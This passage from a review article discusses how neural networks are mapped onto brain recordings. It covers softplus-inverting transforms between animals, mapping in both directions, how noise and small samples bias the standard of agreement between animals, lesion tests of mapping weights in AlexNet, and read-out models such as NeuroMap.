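Soft matching, which pairs individual units, predicted worst in all three populations and was less specific than ridge regression. In people, sparse regression also lost accuracy and specificity. Thobani and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction and the ability to identify a mechanism do not conflict, although the trade-off between flexibility and recovery might suggest otherwise. Their specificity measure tests whether a mapping separates brain areas, whereas the recovery tests described earlier checked whether it separates rival networks, so a mapping could do well on one and badly on the other.

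### The activation function inside the mapping

Thobani and colleagues simulated versions of AlexNet that earlier work had used to model mouse vision. They gave the networks noisy units and a smooth activation function, softplus, which turns a unit's summed input x into the output ln(1 + eˣ). The summed inputs in different copies, before the activation function, were nearly linear transformations of each other at every layer, but ridge regression predicted one copy's outputs from another's only moderately well in the intermediate layers. The outputs diverged and the next layer's inputs converged again, a pattern the team calls zippering.

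In a two-neuron example of this, neuron A receives inputs of −2, −1, 1 and 2 for four images, and neuron B, in another animal, receives the same numbers with opposite signs. The two sets of inputs are perfectly linearly related, but softplus turns A's inputs into outputs of 0.13, 0.31, 1.31 and 2.13, and B's into the same values in reverse order. A linear fit from A's outputs to B's explains only 85 per cent of the variance. The team's mapping predicts B's outputs exactly by inverting softplus to recover A's inputs, applying a fitted weighted sum (here, multiplication by −1) and reapplying softplus.

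In the simulated networks, this mapping predicted the same layer of another copy much better than ridge regression did, while still separating different layers. A seven-layer neural network trained on a million responses did not predict substantially better and separated the layers less well. The activation function therefore accounts for most of what linear regression missed.

Nobody knows the exact activation function of a mouse neuron, so the team used a standard transformation that makes responses closer to bell-shaped, followed by a weighted sum and an exponential. This read-out also beat ridge regression, which is some evidence that mouse brains differ from one another in the same way as the simulated copies. In the fMRI data it did not improve on ridge regression, perhaps because each voxel averages over so many neurons that the effect of the activation function disappears.

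If this account is right, researchers have good reason to add one nonlinear step to the mapping without allowing nonlinear mappings in general, because that step has a known role in neurons and improves predictions of one animal's responses from another's. Neither reason depends on which network is being tested.

### What mapping in both directions adds

Predicting the network's units from the brain can expose features that the brain lacks, which a regression in the usual direction can ignore.

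Thobani and colleagues tested this on networks trained with a constraint that makes neighbouring units on a simulated sheet of cortex respond alike. Ridge regression from the networks to human visual areas hardly separated these networks from ones trained without the constraint. Regression from the brain to the networks separated them strongly, and networks with a constraint of intermediate strength scored best. Earlier work had reached the same conclusion with one-to-one matching. In the mice, no mapping had as clear an advantage. Strict mappings separated four networks best when predicting the brain, flexible mappings did so when predicting the networks, and averaging the two directions made the methods roughly equal. *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison*, an earlier workshop abstract on the method, reported that soft matching separated some networks better.

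Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, found that networks that explained about half of the variance in macaque IT often contained units that IT activity could not predict. Mappings between monkeys worked about equally well in both directions, so Muzellec and Kar interpret the asymmetry as a real mismatch between networks and brains.

But the two directions also differ in the number of predictors. A network supplies thousands of units, while a recording may supply fewer than 200 sites. Predictions from 168 sites can capture at most 168 independent directions of a layer's variance. If a layer has 1,000 principal components and the variance of the i-th is proportional to i^(−α), the first 168 components hold about 40 per cent of the variance when α is 0.5 and 96 per cent when α is 1.5. In the first case, no recording of 168 sites could explain more than about 40 per cent, even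 from a brain region that contained every feature of the layer. Two monkeys with similar numbers of recorded sites face the same limit in both directions, so the symmetry between them does not rule out this explanation.

A training experiment suggests that the limit matters. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained versions of ResNet-50 without labels or neural data, adding a penalty that pushed α towards a chosen value. They then compared one late layer with recordings from 168 sites in macaque IT. In the networks with the highest α, the share of variance in the network's units that IT explained rose from 12 to 29 per cent. Predictions of IT from the network became somewhat worse, and the layer's effective dimensionality fell. The networks may have become more like IT, but part of the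 gain may only reflect that a layer with fewer important directions is easier to predict from a small sample. A constraint that makes neighbouring units alike could raise this share for the same reason. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of recorded sites would help separate these explanations.

### Noise and small samples in the standard

A standard taken from animals depends on the quality of the recordings. The usual correction removes the effect of noise in the responses that a mapping predicts, but not in the responses it predicts from, which are noisy when they come from a brain but usually not when they come from a network. Thobani and colleagues call noise in the predicting responses a major open challenge.

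Suppose two people's brain regions carry exactly the same signal, with a variance of 1, and the recording adds noise with a variance of 1. One person's data can then explain only half of the other's signal. A network that captures 60 per cent of the signal would seem to match the second person better than the first person does, even though the two people's signals are identical. If the researcher instead averages the recordings of nine such people, the noise variance falls to 1/9 and the average explains 90 per cent of the signal, so the network clearly falls short.

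For their video data, Höfling and colleagues predicted each person's responses both from single other people and from the average of the other nine. The average gave a substantially higher reference, and they suggest that it may be the more meaningful target. When they used weighted sums, networks reached or passed the agreement between pairs of people. This shows that a network can predict a person's responses as well as one noisy recording of another person does, which is a weaker claim than being as brain-like as another person.

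The lower reference comes from *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that networks should differ from brains no more than brains differ from each other, and recommends the strictest mapping class that suits the question. A network passes only if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the network-to-animal and animal-to-animal distances, and the network-to-animal distances are not systematically larger. Networks already reach about 90 per cent of the agreement between animals in widely used IT data, but remain far below it in a region of the frontal cortex.

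The statistical condition is easier to meet with fewer animals. With two monkeys, there are two distances between animals, one in each direction, and two between the network and the animals. These four distances can be assigned to the two groups in only six ways, so a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1/6 (about 0.17). Any network would therefore meet the condition at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the verdict would depend on a comparison of two averages. With four animals, there are twelve distances between animals and four to the network, and the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 1,820. Each animal contributes to several distances, so they are not independent, and the test is weaker than even that figure suggests.

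*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) shows mathematically that two common similarity measures, CKA and canonical correlation analysis, are systematically too low when researchers record only a small part of a population. The size of this error can vary between brain areas. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) compared macaque responses to repeated showings of 100 images and found that they varied more between showings in IT than in earlier visual areas. A standard based on agreement between animals may therefore be easier to reach in IT than in V1 merely because IT is noisier.

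The small number of stimuli also affects which mapping appears best. With only 118 stimuli for the mice, a mapping that needs many examples is unlikely to reach its full accuracy. The team could not use the seven-layer network as a check on the human data, because 1,000 responses were too few to train it. Ridge regression is therefore the best of the mappings they could fit to people, and a larger data set might favour a more flexible or more specific one. They suggest that the best class may combine the activation function with limits on how freely units can mix.

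These errors mostly shift the standard for all networks at once, so a mapping fixed between animals can't favour a network just because it fits that network well. But networks with the same total score can capture different parts of the brain's response. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) breaks the responses of a person's brain area into dimensions that are reproducible across repeated showings, then tests which of them can be predicted from other people's brains. In data from the Natural Scenes Dataset, networks with nearly identical accuracy recovered these dimensions to different degrees and in different patterns. Comparing brains can therefore show how much of a response a network ought to predict, and which parts.

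### Testing the weights by damage

A mapping that passes a test between animals may still give large weights to units that don't matter to the network. In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish information that a system encodes from information that it uses, and call for interventions to tell the two apart, as Pohl and colleagues do.

They illustrated this with the average response of one person's right fusiform face area. They predicted it from the same 4,096 units in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, once with ridge regression and once with a sparse regression that allowed only positive weights. For each, they chose the strength of the penalty by the score on 1,000 images that were not used to fit the weights. The two mappings predicted the responses to those images about equally well.

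Next, for each mapping, they zeroed the outputs of the 41 units (1 per cent of the layer) with the largest absolute weights, and measured how much the network's accuracy dropped for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The drops from the two lesions correlated at only 0.149 across categories. Several of the categories whose accuracy dropped most after the sparse mapping's lesion, such as "trombone" and "balance beam", have photographs that show people's faces. Those whose accuracy dropped most after the ridge lesion included "container ship" and "pole".

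Two mappings can predict the same response from different units because a layer holds the same information in several places. In an invented example, a face region's response equals unit 1's activation minus unit 2's, and also twice unit 3's.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Face region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Trombone player | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ship | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
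| Empty field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge regression with a very small penalty gives the units weights of 0.67, −0.67 and 0.67. The sparse positive mapping uses unit 3 alone, with a weight close to 2. Both mappings predict the face region almost perfectly, but a lesion based on the ridge weights also removes unit 2, which responds only to the ship. Its large negative weight helps predict the face region, but removing the unit would harm ship recognition. Something similar may explain why recognition of "container ship" got worse in AlexNet.

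Prince and colleagues favour sparse positive weights partly because AlexNet's units pass on only positive signals. A mapping that reverses a unit's sign therefore uses a signal that the next layer never receives directly. Sparse weights also limit how much the mapping can mix units. But sparse mappings were less accurate and less specific than ridge regression when Thobani and colleagues predicted one person's voxels from another's. Ridge weights may be better for connecting two recordings, in which every voxel blends many neurons, and sparse weights better for identifying units that a network uses for faces.

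The lesions show that mappings can predict equally well but imply different functions. Data from one region in one subject cannot show how common this is, or which mapping is right. The correlation of 0.149 also needs a baseline, such as the correlation between lesions from two ridge fits to different halves of the images. If each category has only 50 test photographs, as in the standard ImageNet validation set, one extra mistake lowers its accuracy by two percentage points. Removing 41 units may change accuracy in most categories by no more than that, so noise alone could keep the correlation low.

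More importantly, the experiment compared two predicted patterns of damage with each other, not with real damage. People with damage to face-selective cortex can have trouble recognising faces, which fits the sparse lesion better, but they have not taken a test with 1,000 ImageNet categories. Researchers could stimulate or silence a region in monkeys and compare the effect on the monkeys' choices with the effect of silencing the mapped units, which could show that the weights are wrong. Sexton and Love also intervened by replacing a layer with brain activity, but this changes the whole layer and so provides little evidence about individual weights.

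### Turning the read-out into a hypothesis

For behaviour, researchers can also state in advance how the brain might read its own visual areas and build each possibility into a network. Singer, Cichy and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting computational models of task-dependent readout from the ventral visual stream*, compared three such routes in a conference study. All used an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet, with its weights frozen:

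- In the single read-out, only the network's last fully connected layer before the classifier, standing for IT, supplied the decision.
- With direct access, the decision stage received the outputs of every convolutional block, each averaged over positions in the image.
- With attentional routing, the task multiplied the strength of features at earlier stages, and the decision still came from the late layer.

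In every network, the chosen route led to a small layer of 10 to 40 units, which the task also modulated, and a classifier with two possible answers. The researchers trained these added parts on two tasks that used the same kind of picture, an object with a coloured outline on a textured background. One task was to classify the object as animate or inanimate, and the other was to classify the outline as red or blue. Then 29 people did both tasks with 120 new pictures, each shown for a fifth of a second.

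All three routes did equally well on animacy, and better than people. On colour, the single read-out did worse than the other two and worse than people, evidently because the late layer of this AlexNet lacked a usable signal for the outline's colour. Other work has decoded simple features such as colour from IT itself, so this result is evidence against reading only AlexNet's late layer, and less direct evidence against the idea that the brain reads only IT.

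The researchers then correlated the classifier's output for each picture with people's reaction times, expecting faster responses where the output was stronger. Averaged over tasks and sizes of the small layer, the correlation was stronger for attentional routing than for direct access (p = 0.018). It was also stronger than for the single read-out, but this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The single read-out and direct access did not differ significantly (p = 0.882). Direct access could do the colour task as well as people, which the single read-out could not, but it predicted reaction times less well than attentional routing.

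As in Brain-Score's behavioural test, the added weights were trained on the correct answers and not on human data, which makes this a fairer test than choosing the best-fitting layer for each task. The result still depends on one backbone and on the assumption that a stronger output means a faster response. Attentional routing also changes the activations inside the network, so its advantage may come partly from better features at the late layer. If the read-out is defined as everything after the chosen activations, the attention signals are part of the model, because they act on earlier layers.

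The study also illustrates how a read-out can be a claim about the brain. Silencing feedback to V1 should leave the colour decision largely intact if the brain reads early areas directly, but impair it if the brain works by attention. Fitting a separate read-out for each task yields no such prediction.

### Training the read-out in

A more radical approach is to give up the separate mapping. *Linking neural representations to behavior with a unified model of human vision*, a May 2026 conference abstract by Dudipala, Deb and colleagues, does this with a network called NeuroMap. The network is built on a vision transformer, and certain internal tokens stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT. These tokens are trained to match human fMRI responses from the MOSAIC collection, while an output layer learns to predict people's choices between two alternatives in the DreamSim data set.

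On held-out data from the Natural Scenes Dataset, the noise-corrected correlations between the internal units and brain responses were 0.59 for V1, 0.66 for V2, 0.68 for V4 and 0.57 for IT. The output matched human choices 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but how good that is depends on how often people agree with each other on the same choices. The team says that NeuroMap, unlike a standard encoding model, needs no separate mapper to turn its features into brain predictions, and that the joint training adds very few parameters.

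In one sense this only moves the fitting into the network. Any network with a fitted linear mapping W can be redrawn with one more layer, whose units are W·f_l(x). The predictions stay the same, but the mapping now looks like part of the network. Training the internal units on brain data goes further, because it can change the features as well as the weights that combine them. A good match with V4 no longer supports the claim that a network trained only to recognise objects comes to resemble V4, which was the main reason for interest in the unfitted networks.

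Training on brain data also does not single out one mechanism, as St-Yves and colleagues showed with hierarchical and non-hierarchical networks. NeuroMap's designers chose which tokens stand for which area, so the order of its areas reflects their choice and not the data. Each newly recorded person will also need a mapping, because their voxels sample the cortex differently from those used in training. The researcher will then have to decide again how flexible the mapping may be, and the natural choice would be one calibrated between people.

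The approach nevertheless lets researchers test how the units matched to a brain area affect the network's choices. In an ordinary encoding model, the fitted weights only predict voxel responses, so they have no effect on the network's behaviour. NeuroMap links the units that match the brain to the output within one network. The team therefore proposes to silence or stimulate the units for one area and measure the effect on the network's choices. If silencing the V4 units impaired different choices from those impaired by inactivating V4 in an animal, the model itself would have failed, because there would be no separate regression to refit.

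Researchers have started to do the same with language. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes "brain-tuning", which adjusts a pretrained language model so that its internal representations match brain activity recorded during a natural task. She argues for treating such models as organisms that researchers can perturb. For that purpose, it matters less how much of the match came from fitting, provided that the researcher freezes the model before perturbing it and has kept the effects of real perturbations out of the training data.
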